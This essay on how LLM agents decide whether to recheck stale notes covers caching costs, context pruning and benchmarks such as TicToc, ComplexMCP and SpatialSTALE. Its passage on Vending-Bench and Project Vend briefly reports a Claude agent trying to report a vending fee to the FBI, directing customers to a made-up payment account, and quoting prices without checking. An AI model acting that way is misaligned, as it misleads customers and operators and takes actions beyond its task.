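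Kausik and colleagues tested two additions to four existing harnesses, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. The questions covered long conversations, Wikipedia articles and code repositories. First they replaced the agent's growing history with a short summary of the facts it had found and the questions still open. On multi-step Wikipedia questions, this raised the score of one harness, IRCoT, from 14.4% to 25.9%. Another harness, ReAct, fell from 29.6% to 12.2% when they deleted its history without replacing it, but scored 36.8% with the summary.

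In the paper's results, the better of two summary formats scored below the unmodified harness in 2 of 12 comparisons, by 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, although the paper states that the summary never makes an agent worse.

The other addition stops an agent whose search has stalled. It compares each query with recent ones and counts how many of the retrieved passages are new. If the queries stay similar and bring up little new text for several rounds, the harness makes the agent answer. For IRCoT on code questions, this saved 39% of tokens (the units of text that models process) and improved accuracy. Asking the model whether its search had stalled worked badly. With a cautious prompt, it used 159% more tokens than with no check, and with a neutral prompt, it stopped too early and lost accuracy.

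This check would be risky when the state being queried can change. An agent waiting for a build to finish has to send the same query several times, and most of the results will contain nothing new. Under Kausik and colleagues' test, this counts as a stalled search, even though each result confirms that the build is still running. A harness using this check would need to exempt such queries.

### Where does the change rate come from?

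All the calculations about stale notes need a value for r. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) notes that Cho and Garcia-Molina's optimal visit rates require known change rates. Nam and colleagues' best program for problems with a limited number of states had to learn how states change. In a simulation of intensive care for sepsis, it looked at every step of 1,000 practice episodes before it planned when to look. With a penalty of 0.1 per look, it then scored 0.754 on average, against 0.492 for a program that always looked. But a language model agent that opens an unfamiliar repository has had no practice there, and it may have seen the configuration file only once.

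The agent can sometimes estimate the rate of change from a record. If the git history contains six commits to the file in the past 30 days, the file changes about once every 120 hours (not counting uncommitted edits), and the port line changes at most that often. But many web pages and databases offer no history. If the agent has only its own observations, it learns little from finding no change. A fact that stayed the same for 24 hours could still have a change rate of 0.125 per hour, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of a day without changes. In the connection test, that rate would raise p from 0.23 to 0.95 and make a second look worthwhile.

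The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it described their data well for pages that changed every ten days on average, but they visited only once a day, so they couldn't see how changes were distributed within a day. Changes to software tend to cluster around releases and working hours. A port that changes once every 100 hours on average may stay the same for months, then change every two hours on the afternoon when a team moves its servers. On that afternoon, an hour-old note has a 41% chance of being wrong, but an agent using the long-run average would estimate 3%.

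Nam and colleagues also assume that a look is never wrong, that its cost is known in advance and that the world keeps changing in the same way. Agents often can't rely on these assumptions, and some researchers have relaxed them. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (2023) finds that agents can measure too conservatively when they don't know exactly how the world changes, and proposes a more lenient rule. The 2025 crawling paper uses imperfect signals that a page may have changed. A coding agent has similar signals, such as a file's modification time, which it can often check without reading the file.

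An agent often needs only a rough value for r. Before the $5 deployment, it should look again whatever r is, because the chance of a mistake in the original note alone justifies it. For the connection test, a look after a day would be worthwhile only if the port changed almost four times as often as assumed. The loss L varies far more than r, and the agent usually knows more about it. The agent may not know how often a database table changes, but it can tell whether it is about to read or delete it.

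## What does looking again cost in practice?

Having a current model read an 8,000-token file once costs roughly $0.03, the price of a look in the last section. A token is about four characters of English text, so a file of that size holds several hundred lines of code. The $0.03 covers only the reading. The file also stays in the agent's context afterward, and some looks take hours or need another person's time.

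### One file, fifty steps

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, at $4 per million input tokens, so reading the file once costs $0.032. But the harness sends the file again with every later request, which adds $1.60 over 50 further steps.

*Read Less, Solve More* (2026) expresses this burden as

Σ |eᵢ| Rᵢ

where |eᵢ| is the number of tokens that a read adds at step i, and Rᵢ is the number of later calls that still contain them. A file that the agent opens early costs more than the same file opened near the end. In the paper's tests on tasks where little of the material mattered, agents that read everything used up to 17.3 times as many tokens as agents that read selectively, and didn't score higher.

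Providers reduce the cost of carrying text with prompt caching. They store their processing of a request and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. For the 8,000-token file, that gives:

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| First read | $0.032 | $0.040 |
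| 50 further steps | $1.60 | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.63 | $0.12 |

The cached price is the realistic one for most coding agents. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache.

Searching a file for one line can cost nearly as much as reading the whole file. A search for the line with the port number may return only 20 tokens, but the agent usually has to make an extra request to get them, and that request includes everything in its context window. With 100,000 tokens in the window, the request costs $0.02 at the cached price and $0.40 at the full price. The agent can avoid most of this cost by putting the search in the same command as something it was going to run anyway.

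Looking again also costs more when it takes longer than the cache lasts. If a test run takes ten minutes, the five-minute cache expires and the provider has to process and store those 100,000 tokens again, which costs $0.50 instead of $0.02. Developers can avoid this by paying $8 per million tokens to store the text for an hour.

These prices vary by model and change often. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Reading the file once with that model costs about $0.06.

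### Loading less in the first place

An agent that uses just-in-time retrieval loads a file only when it needs it, and often needs only part of it. In Anthropic's 2025 account, Claude Code analyses large databases by writing targeted queries and using commands that print only the beginning or end of a file. Before opening a file, an agent can also guess what it is for from its name and folder, how complex it is from its size, and sometimes whether it is still relevant from its timestamp.

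Anthropic warns that exploring at run time is slower than using prepared data, and that an agent without good tools and guidance can waste its context window on dead ends. It suggests that loading some data at the start may work better for material that changes less, such as legal or financial documents.

But preparing the data doesn't necessarily save money. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents a package of up to about 14,000 tokens of code that a search program had selected as relevant to the bug. The agents made 18–34% fewer read and search commands. Random code of the same length had no such effect, so the agents were evidently using the package. But even with cached input at a tenth of the full price, runs with the package cost 33–42% more, and the agents didn't fix measurably more bugs. They took fewer turns, which fits Anthropic's claim about speed. A smaller package, containing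 only the three most promising functions (about 1,200 tokens), achieved a third to a half of the reduction in searching, and those runs cost roughly the same as runs with no package.

A second agent can also do the looking. According to Anthropic, such a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring, then return a summary of 1,000–2,000 tokens. This saves room in the main agent's context window, but the main agent then has another model's summary instead of the file's text.

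### Why deleting old output can raise the bill

Once the agent has finished with the file, the harness could remove it to save $0.0016 on every later request. But how a model processes each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the provider can reuse its work only up to the first change. If the harness replaces the file with a placeholder, the provider has to process all the unchanged text after it again.

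Yang and colleagues give a rule for when removal saves money. Let B be the number of tokens removed, S the number that come after them, R the number of remaining requests, and c the price of cached input as a fraction of the full price. Removal pays if

R c B > (1 − c) S

In one example, an agent removes an old output of 1,000 tokens from its context, so the 5,000 tokens after it have to be reprocessed at full price. Cached tokens cost a tenth of full price (c = 0.1), so the reprocessing costs the equivalent of an extra 4,500 full-price tokens, while each later request saves the equivalent of 100. The agent has to make more than 45 further requests before the removal saves money.

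Suppose 40,000 tokens have accumulated since the agent read the 8,000-token file. Storing those tokens again with Opus 5.5 costs $0.20, while reusing them costs $0.008. The harness saves $0.0016 per request, so it needs 120 requests to recover the difference, and many coding tasks are over by then.

Anthropic's *Context editing*, a guide for developers, describes a tool that automatically removes old tool results. By default, it starts when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps only the results of the three most recent tool calls. Developers can set a minimum amount to clear, so that the tool doesn't invalidate the cache just to remove a few hundred tokens. It leaves the older calls in place by default, so the agent can still see which file it opened and can open it again. The developer's program keeps the full history, but the agent can consult a cleared result there only if the developer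 has given it a way to do so.

Clearing old results can save money. It also makes room in the context window and removes text that might distract the model. An agent with an almost full window may have to clear something even if this raises the bill.

### Do agents miss what they can no longer see?

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from JetBrains Research, compared three ways of handling old tool results. The first kept everything. The second replaced all but the ten most recent results with placeholders, but kept the agent's reasoning and commands. The third used a model to summarise the 21 oldest turns whenever 31 had accumulated, and kept the latest ten word for word. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with up to 250 turns per problem.

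Each entry gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem:

| Model | Keep everything | Hide old results | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
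| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Hiding old results cut the cost by about half or more in four of the five cases, and summaries did no better overall. The paper's results show that both methods significantly reduced the share of problems solved with Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode (where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts), although the paper states that neither method caused a significant drop.

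Summaries also seemed to keep agents running longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with hidden results. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. On a subset of 50 problems, hiding results first and summarising only much later was 7% cheaper than hiding alone. In OpenHands, another harness, keeping only ten results badly hurt performance, and hiding matched summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58.

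Yang and colleagues tested the ten-result version again on 201 problems with two newer Qwen models. It cut costs by 19% and 25% when cached input had no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached input was priced at a tenth of the full price. Costs rose because, from the eleventh command onwards, the harness hides one more result at every step, so the provider must reprocess nearly everything since that result. The same reversal occurred in SWE-agent, the harness that Lindenbauer and colleagues used. Opus 5.5's cached price is a twentieth of the full price, which would make the increase even larger under Yang and colleagues' cost formula.

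The agents mostly didn't need the hidden text. With one of the Qwen models, they re-fetched content only about two more times per run than agents that could see everything, and the share of problems solved hardly changed with either model. This supports the idea that agents can drop old results and reopen the few they need.

But even a few extra looks can use up the savings. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding results in batches, only when their rule predicted a saving. In SWE-agent, with cached input at a tenth of the full price, runs grew from 92 to 116 steps and cost 9.6% more than runs with nothing hidden. The runs would have cost less if the agents had behaved as before. With GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, the same rule saved about 13%, because each removal had more steps in which to recover its cost. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness the researchers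 tried was consistently cheaper than keeping everything across the range of current prices. They used open models with thinking turned off and calculated costs from token counts instead of actual bills, so the figures may differ for the largest commercial models.

### How often do agents read the same file again?

Coding agents use most of their tokens to read. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that commands that inspect files and folders accounted for 76.1% of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this reading is repeated. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same problems and found that the more expensive ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, repeated an earlier action on the same file in about half of their file actions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repeated fewer.

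When one model attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive attempts contained far more repeated views and edits, but accuracy stopped improving at intermediate cost. The repetition may be a symptom of trouble, since a stuck agent will probably reopen files more often, so this result doesn't show that rereading is useless. Agents also have good reason to look at a file they have just edited. Yang and colleagues found that 40% of agents' rereads of code from the prepared package were checks of their own edits, and another 29% restored text that the harness had removed.

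*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) counted 61 repeated reads in nine coding sessions, 24 of them of content the agent had first read before a compaction. Three sessions contained 55 of the 61, and four had none. The paper calls these reads waste and estimates that they added about 78,000 tokens. At Opus 5.5's price for storing new text, that is $0.39, or about four cents per session. The space they take up in the context window matters more than the price, because it brings the next compaction closer, and more rereading after it. In the worst session, they took up about 31,600 tokens, a sixth of the window.

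How often agents return to a file can also depend on how tidy the code is. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks on tidier and messier versions of the same code. On one group of tasks, agents opened about as many different files in both versions, but in the tidier version they returned to files they had already opened about half as often.

### Half a second to see, much longer to think

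Agents that operate a computer through its screen take a screenshot each time they look at it. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measured how long this takes in two common test environments, Gym-Anything and OSWorld. In Gym-Anything, a click followed by a screenshot took 2.8 seconds, but 2.1 seconds was a fixed wait, presumably to let the screen settle. Capturing and transferring the image took half a second, about as long as Gray and Fu's students needed to look at a detail in plain view. In OSWorld, the click and screenshot took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds without the fixed wait.

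A model call usually takes far longer than taking a screenshot. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, and that most of the time went on model calls for planning and judging progress. Even the best of the 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, so an unnecessary look late in a long task is especially slow.

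For comparison, people in *OS-Omni* (2026) averaged 201 seconds and 68 steps per task across five operating systems. That is about three seconds per step, including the time to decide what to do.

The 2025 results predate the latest models, which are faster. According to Franzen, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and that customers can get up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. Caching saves time as well as money. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, a documentation page for Claude Code, an action that breaks the cache makes the next response slower.

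### Fees, limits and other people's servers

Looking something up on the web costs little if the page is short. Anthropic charges $0.01 per web search, and opening a page adds only the price of its tokens. The company estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens, which cost $0.01 to read with Opus 5.5, and that a research paper has about 125,000, which cost $0.50. An agent that loads a whole paper to check one number also fills an eighth of a million-token context window.

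Many services also limit how often a customer can query them. If a service allows 60 requests an hour and ten agents share the account equally, each can look once every ten minutes. Like a web crawler, the agents then have to choose which facts to recheck, because a request used on one fact can't be used on another.

Load on the queried system is easier to overlook, because the agent's operator may not pay for it. An agent that checks a database once a minute sends 1,440 queries a day, and a thousand such agents send 1.44 million. If each query takes a tenth of a second of processor time, answering them all takes 40 hours of processor time a day. An agent that ignores this load will look too often. Agents can reduce the load by first asking whether anything has changed, which many web servers can answer without sending the page.

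### When a look takes hours, or a favour

Some facts still hold and the agent can check them, but doing so takes a lot of time or other resources. A test suite, for example, may print only a few lines, which the agent can read quickly, but take six hours to run. Facts about states that no longer exist are a different problem, because the agent can't observe those states again, whatever resources it has.

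The agent can often avoid the wait by checking whether anything relevant has changed. If its note includes the version of the code that passed, git can list every committed change since then in about a second. If there are none, and nothing outside the code has changed, the old result probably still holds. If only one component has changed, the agent may be able to run only the tests for that component. If the note contains only "tests pass", the agent can't do this because it has no version to compare with the current code.

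Looking again is harder when the data come from a physical experiment. An agent that plans laboratory experiments can reopen the data file at any time, but someone has to repeat the measurement to check whether it was right. Repeating it can use up a scarce sample, occupy an instrument that others have booked, or take weeks while cells grow.

The fee for paid data can exceed every other cost of looking again. If a supplier charges $30 for a company's credit report, one request costs as much as reading the 8,000-token file more than 900 times. The agent should keep the report if the licence allows it, and buy a new one only when a decision depends on information that may have changed.

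Some checks disturb systems that an agent should leave alone. The most direct way to find out whether a backup server will take over is to switch off the main one, but if the backup fails, customers lose the service. Even a harmless-looking check can have side effects, as when an agent locks an account by trying an old password several times to see whether it still works.

Asking a person again takes their time and patience. If a question takes up five minutes of a colleague's time at $60 an hour, it costs $5, over 150 times as much as reading the file. By the rule for when to look, an agent that thinks its note has a 23% chance of being wrong should ask only if a mistake would cost more than about $22. The colleague may also have forgotten what they said, or changed their mind. Asking again is a way to learn what they want now, but the agent can check what they originally asked for by reading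 a few lines in a saved copy of their message.

### What is still worth writing down

Reading a short configuration file costs so little that a note of its contents saves almost nothing. A note of the file's location can save more, because an agent without it has to search, and each search sends another request with the full context. Notes also save money when they replace a lot of reading. A 100-token note of one result from a research paper costs about a tenth of a cent to carry through 50 steps at the cached price, while the whole paper costs $1.25.

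Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing old results with short, automatically generated digests instead of blank placeholders. On 78 problems, using digests cost 17.7% less than hiding results in batches without them, but 2.4% more than hiding nothing. In GLM-4.7-Flash's long runs, digests cost 13–17% less than hiding nothing.

Failed attempts belong in the notes too. An agent could find out again that a certain fix doesn't work by trying it again, but this might take an hour. The standard instructions for one version of Anthropic's compaction ask the model to list which approaches failed and why. When an agent has both Anthropic's clearing tool and memory files, it also receives a warning before old results disappear, so that it can save what it needs. For the six-hour test run, it could save this:

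> Full test suite passed at 12:04 on commit 3f2a91c. Took 6 h. Log: /logs/run-118.txt

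## Do agents look again when they should?

An agent that reads the note about the six-hour test run still has to decide whether to rely on that result or check again. It can over-check, wasting time and money when the earlier result was good enough, or under-check, acting on an old result when checking again would have been worth it.

### Three seconds, three hours or three months later

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how agents decide whether to look again. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent, across 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool to fetch information or carry out a request. The user's next message may repeat a question, ask for a comparison of two items the agent looked up separately, or ask whether a booking still stands. The agent can answer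 from what it already has or call the tool again.

The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different gaps before the last message. The average gaps depended on how quickly the facts change:

| Facts change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Now and then | Hotel rooms and prices | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
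| Fast | Live auction price | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 samples. They chose between a direct answer and a new tool call, or said which way they leaned if they were unsure. The researchers kept only the 3,016 samples with a clear preference, so the test leaves out the other 46%, which were harder to decide.

An agent's score is the normalized alignment rate:

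½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

TP counts the samples where people wanted a tool call and the agent made one, and FN counts those where they wanted one and the agent didn't make it. TN counts the samples where people preferred a direct answer and the agent made no call, and FP counts those where it made one anyway. The score is the average of the agent's success rates on these two kinds of sample. An agent that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

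It's unclear in how many of the 3,016 samples people wanted a tool call. One author's summary of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) gives 1,112 where they did and 1,904 where they didn't. But the paper rates judgments from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), and its cut-offs for the two groups appear to reverse that scale, so the counts may be swapped. In the first version of the study, *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025), people wanted a call in 1,147 of 1,379 clear cases, which makes a swap more plausible.

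The counts don't affect the score, because both kinds of sample have equal weight. Swapped scoring would turn 65% into 35%, but a swap seems unlikely because the first version used simpler labels and got similar results.

### What the timestamps changed

Without timestamps, the 18 models did only slightly better than guessing, and the best scored just above 55%. This isn't surprising, since a person also couldn't tell whether an auction price was stale without knowing when the agent fetched it. But even with timestamps on the messages, no model scored above 65%.

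The first version of the study, which tested 12 models, suggests a reason. With timestamps, every model called tools more often, both where people wanted a call and where they didn't. Good use of the timestamps would have meant more calls in the first case and fewer in the second. Suppose an agent makes a call in 30% of the samples where people want one and 20% of those where they don't. It scores (30 + 80)/2 = 55%. If timestamps raise both figures by 20 points, it still scores (50 + 60)/2 = 55%, because it misses fewer wanted calls but makes more unwanted ones.

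The models also differed in how often they called tools when they had no timestamps. Ministral-8B, a small open model, called them on nearly every sample, while OpenAI's models mostly didn't.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble working out elapsed time from the timestamps by adding a phrase such as "2 minutes passed" to the message. Most models didn't improve, and the few that did gained no more than 4 points. A model also has to consider how fast the particular fact changes, since an auction price can be outdated after two minutes while a baggage policy rarely is. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned time. Some models reasoned that a call was unnecessary and then made it, or reasoned that it was necessary and then didn't make it.

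The models seem to have used the length of the conversation to decide when to look again. Longer conversations usually span more time, so the researchers compared samples with similar time gaps, in one group about three minutes and in the other about three days. In both groups, the models called tools more often in longer conversations. They may have been treating the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information was.

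Judging how old information is by turn count would cause trouble in a coding session. An agent can take fifty turns in ten minutes, then wait overnight for its user and resume with only one more turn. The fifty turns would seem to matter more than the night. Compaction might make this worse, because it shortens the history without making any of the facts newer.

### Reminders, rules and training

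The simplest remedy was a reminder in the instructions that the environment may change and that the agent should be aware of how much time has passed. This had little or no effect.

Cheng and colleagues then added worked examples. In one, an agent has a tool that measures soil moisture. It doesn't need to measure again if the soil was wet five minutes ago, but it does if that was four days ago. The first version of the study used different examples of the same kind, which substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen-3-8B, when given no such examples, scored about the same with long reasoning as without it.

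Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the one people preferred. They gave more weight to samples where the judges agreed strongly than to near-ties. They trained five small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. According to the author's summary, alignment improved substantially across the models.

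The models hadn't trained on the test scenarios, so they can't have memorised the answers. But the test used the same time gaps and the same kind of short conversation as the training, so it's less clear whether the training would help an agent decide when to reopen a file during a long task.

### Are people's choices the right ones?

Cheng and colleagues asked the judges to consider how much time had passed and how quickly the information changes. In the rule for when to look, these two things determine p, the probability that the old result is wrong. The instructions didn't include the loss from acting on a wrong result or the resources a look uses.

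Suppose a bank changes its savings rate once every 60 days on average. Three days after an agent last checked the rate, the chance that it has changed is about 5%. If checking again costs $0.03, it's worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than about $0.62, and someone about to move their savings has more than that at stake. Many people would probably still call the check unnecessary. If the judges preferred a direct answer, an agent that checked would lose points for over-checking, even though it had made the better choice.

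The judges also had only two responses to choose from. An agent asked about an auction could instead say the price was $40 three minutes ago and let the user decide whether that's recent enough. This may be the best answer for a user who is only curious.

So a score of 65% doesn't mean an agent makes the wrong choice 35% of the time. The score also counts any attempt to call a tool, even with the wrong arguments, so it measures the decision to look and not whether the look would have worked. The effect of conversation length is harder to justify, because the models looked more often in long conversations, where a look takes more resources.

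### Filling gaps

All the models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. A newer study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), tested a simpler decision, whether to check the time. Users returned to a conversation after a break with requests that depended on the date, and the agents had a clock tool. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a large Qwen3.5 model, used the tool in 157 of 168 responses (93.5%) when the user didn't give the date, and in 30 of 168 (17.9%) when the user did.

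This is much more selective than the behaviour in TicToc, but a missing date is easy to notice. In TicToc, the agent already has an answer and has to determine whether it is too old.

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes from earlier work, with links to the records behind them, and could check only two records before acting. Some notes included a constraint that mattered for the decision, as "port 80 is taken" would for an agent choosing a port. Agents checked the source of such a note in about one episode in five, compared with about seven in ten when the researchers removed the constraint from the same note. When the constraint was no longer in force, about three in four of the agents' decisions still followed it.

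Agents in both studies mostly looked when they were missing information. That's sensible when the information they already have is current, as the date was in the clock study. It fails when a note is stale. An agent with a stale note that port 80 is taken, for example, sees no reason to check the port, though it would have checked if it had no note. The students with the video recorder similarly looked just before setting a value and almost never afterwards.

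The constraints paper also cites Nakayashiki (2026), who found that agents mostly check notes that support the plan they already have. An agent can therefore make many checks and still miss the one that would change its plan.

### A banana in the cart

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated apps, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading account. The apps and some standalone utilities offered over 300 tools. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy something when the shopping cart already contains a banana. The agent adds the new item and pays for everything in the cart, including the banana. One tool call to list the cart's contents would have revealed the problem.

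Li and colleagues call this the "clean-slate" bias and describe it as the most pervasive failure in the benchmark. Agents assume that an app starts out empty or in its default state, so they don't check. Strictly speaking, this is a failure to look a first time. The agent has no note about the cart, but that gap in its knowledge didn't prompt it to look. Presumably it never noticed the gap, since the user hadn't mentioned the cart.

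Three volunteers with experience of such agents tried the same tasks, using the same tools through a command line. They got 93.61% of them right, compared with 55.31% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models tested. Both averaged about ten valid calls per task (10.11 for the volunteers and 10.23 for Gemini 3 Flash), so the difference must lie largely in which calls they made and what they did with the results. A task counted as correct only if every required change was made and nothing else changed. Gemini 3 Flash made 85.79% of the required changes, and its rate of unwanted changes was about five times the volunteers'.

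Some agents also failed to retry after a tool call failed. Li and colleagues made some calls fail at random, to imitate the temporary faults of real services. A second attempt would often have shown that the fault had passed, but models tended to treat it as permanent and stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was especially prone to this. It averaged only 2.55 valid calls per task and succeeded in 19.14% of tasks.

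Agents that run a business for months have made similar mistakes. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, agents manage a simulated vending machine by ordering stock by email, waiting for it to arrive and sending a helper to fill the machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. When the helper couldn't stock the missing goods, the agent concluded that the business had failed instead of using its tool to check the storeroom, and it later tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

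Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In the second phase, with newer models, it would still promise low prices and quick deliveries when employees asked for a product, without first using its research tools to check. After the teams required it to check prices and delivery times before answering, its quotes became more realistic.

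### When things change during the task

The apps in *ComplexMCP* change mainly through the agent's own actions, so an agent that has looked at the cart once can keep track of it. The environment in Gaia2, a 2025 benchmark from Meta, also changes by itself, with new events such as messages arriving while the agent works. In the original results, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

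*Words to World* (2026) tested more recent models in SimuHome, a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and thinks. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met every timing requirement on 10 of the 15 tasks that had them. OpenAI's Astra and Sol, running in Codex, each did so on 8. With so few tasks, a difference of two means little. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses than in Claude Code, and in one of them it sometimes didn't set up the later actions that the task required.

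An agent in such a home has to check that its actions worked while there is still time to correct them. If it turns on the heating at six for a room that must be warm by seven, checking at seven is too late.

Harness developers have started to give agents access to the current time. A June 2026 version of Codex CLI can add the time before each request to the model and also gives the agent a clock tool, according to *Time-Aware Agents* (2026), a post on a personal blog. If newer models are like those in TicToc, this alone will help only a little. Newer models may use the time better, but the clock study doesn't show whether they do, because it tested only whether they look up the time when they need it.

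### Why not make the agent look?

A harness could avoid under-checking by automatically refreshing the agent's view of the environment. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), such a refresh raised agents' success rate by 13.43 percentage points when their observations were two steps out of date, but lowered it by 8.96 points when their observations were already accurate. The percentages imply 67 tasks, with a net gain of nine tasks in the first condition and a net loss of six in the second. The two conditions also differed in a delay setting, so staleness may not account for the whole difference.

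Here the extra look made agents fail, as well as wasting money. The new information may not have caused the failures. When the harness only asked agents with accurate observations to plan again, without querying anything, success fell by 14.93 points. Perhaps any interruption can make an agent abandon a plan that was working.

Part of the gain also came from something other than the information the refresh returned. In one version, the harness queried the environment but hid the answer from the agent. When observations were stale, this still raised success by 10.45 points and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Planning again without a query added only 1.49 points, so replanning alone doesn't explain the benefit. The number of tasks rescued by a second look can therefore overstate how much the agents learned from it.

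So a harness that refreshes everything on a schedule can't safely replace good judgment. A rule tied to a particular risk, such as listing the cart's contents before paying, interrupts the agent less often, and does so when a mistake would be serious.

It also helps to check after acting, though an agent can have the evidence on screen and still get the answer wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two such cases from tests in which the researchers altered websites while agents worked. They picked both from runs where the agent scored zero and a person had found the task clear and realistic. In one case, the page marked the result of the agent's action as pending when the agent gave its final answer, which was wrong. The paper blames a failure to verify the outcome, but the agent could have seen the word "pending" without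 loading anything.

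## Do agents believe what they see over what they wrote down?

An agent that noted port 8080 and later reads 9090 in the configuration file has both numbers in its context window and has to choose which to act on. TicToc didn't test this choice, only whether agents would look. The agent should usually act on the new reading. That reading can be wrong, but in the earlier example with imperfect looks, when a reading contradicted a day-old note, there was an 84% chance that the note was wrong. A tool's result can also contradict what the model learned in training, and according to *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), models may rely on either one depending on the conditions.

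### A hole in plain view

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested this choice with FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses an icy grid without stepping into a hole. Their version, SpatialSTALE, uses an 8-by-8 grid. About a quarter of the cells are holes, and there is always a safe route from the start to the goal. The agent has a note for each cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". The notes are all correct at first. Then the researchers turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice without updating the notes.

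At every step, the agent saw the whole current grid as text, along with its position, the goal and the number of steps left, and picked a direction. A run ended when the agent reached the goal, stepped into a hole or had used 50 steps. In one condition, 5 to 7 scattered cells changed before the run. In another, 12 to 16 cells changed in clusters. In a third, cells changed two at a time during the run.

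These are the results for clustered changes. Each entry gives the share of 250 runs in which the agent reached the goal, then the share in which it died:

| Model | Raw notes | Audited notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4%, 74.4% | 32.8%, 31.6% | 28.8%, 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 31.2% | 53.6%, 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0%, 12.0% | 82.0%, 10.0% | 80.0%, 8.0% |
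| GLM-5.1 | 74.8%, 21.6% | 83.2%, 10.0% | 83.2%, 1.6% |

With raw notes, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, died 2.7 times as often as with no notes, although every hole was in view. Sun and Zhang describe three of its runs on the same grid. In one, it followed its notes for nine steps and ended in the hole at (5,4), which a note marked as safe. In another, an audit had removed that note, and GPT-4o went around the hole and reached the goal in 26 steps. In the third, it had no notes. It avoided the holes but wandered until it ran out of steps, two moves from the goal. GPT-4o ran out of steps in 43% of its runs without notes, compared with 11% with raw notes, so some of the deaths it avoided became timeouts rather than successes.

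Agents had the same access to the truth in all these runs, which differed only in whether a competing claim appeared alongside it. Being able to look again therefore helps an agent only if the agent lets what it sees override what it wrote down.

Claude reached the goal more often with no notes than with audited ones in all three conditions. That isn't surprising, because the grid already showed everything a correct note could, so an audit could at most remove the harm done by wrong notes. The experiment therefore measures how much harm wrong notes do, but can't show whether notes are useful. A coding agent, by contrast, sees only a few files at a time, so it can't discard all its notes and work from what is in view.

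### What an audit can fix

For the audited runs, the researchers first had the model compare its notes with the grid, ten notes at a time, and mark each one stale or valid. The harness removed the stale notes, and the model navigated with the rest. If cells changed during the run, the model audited its notes again after each change.

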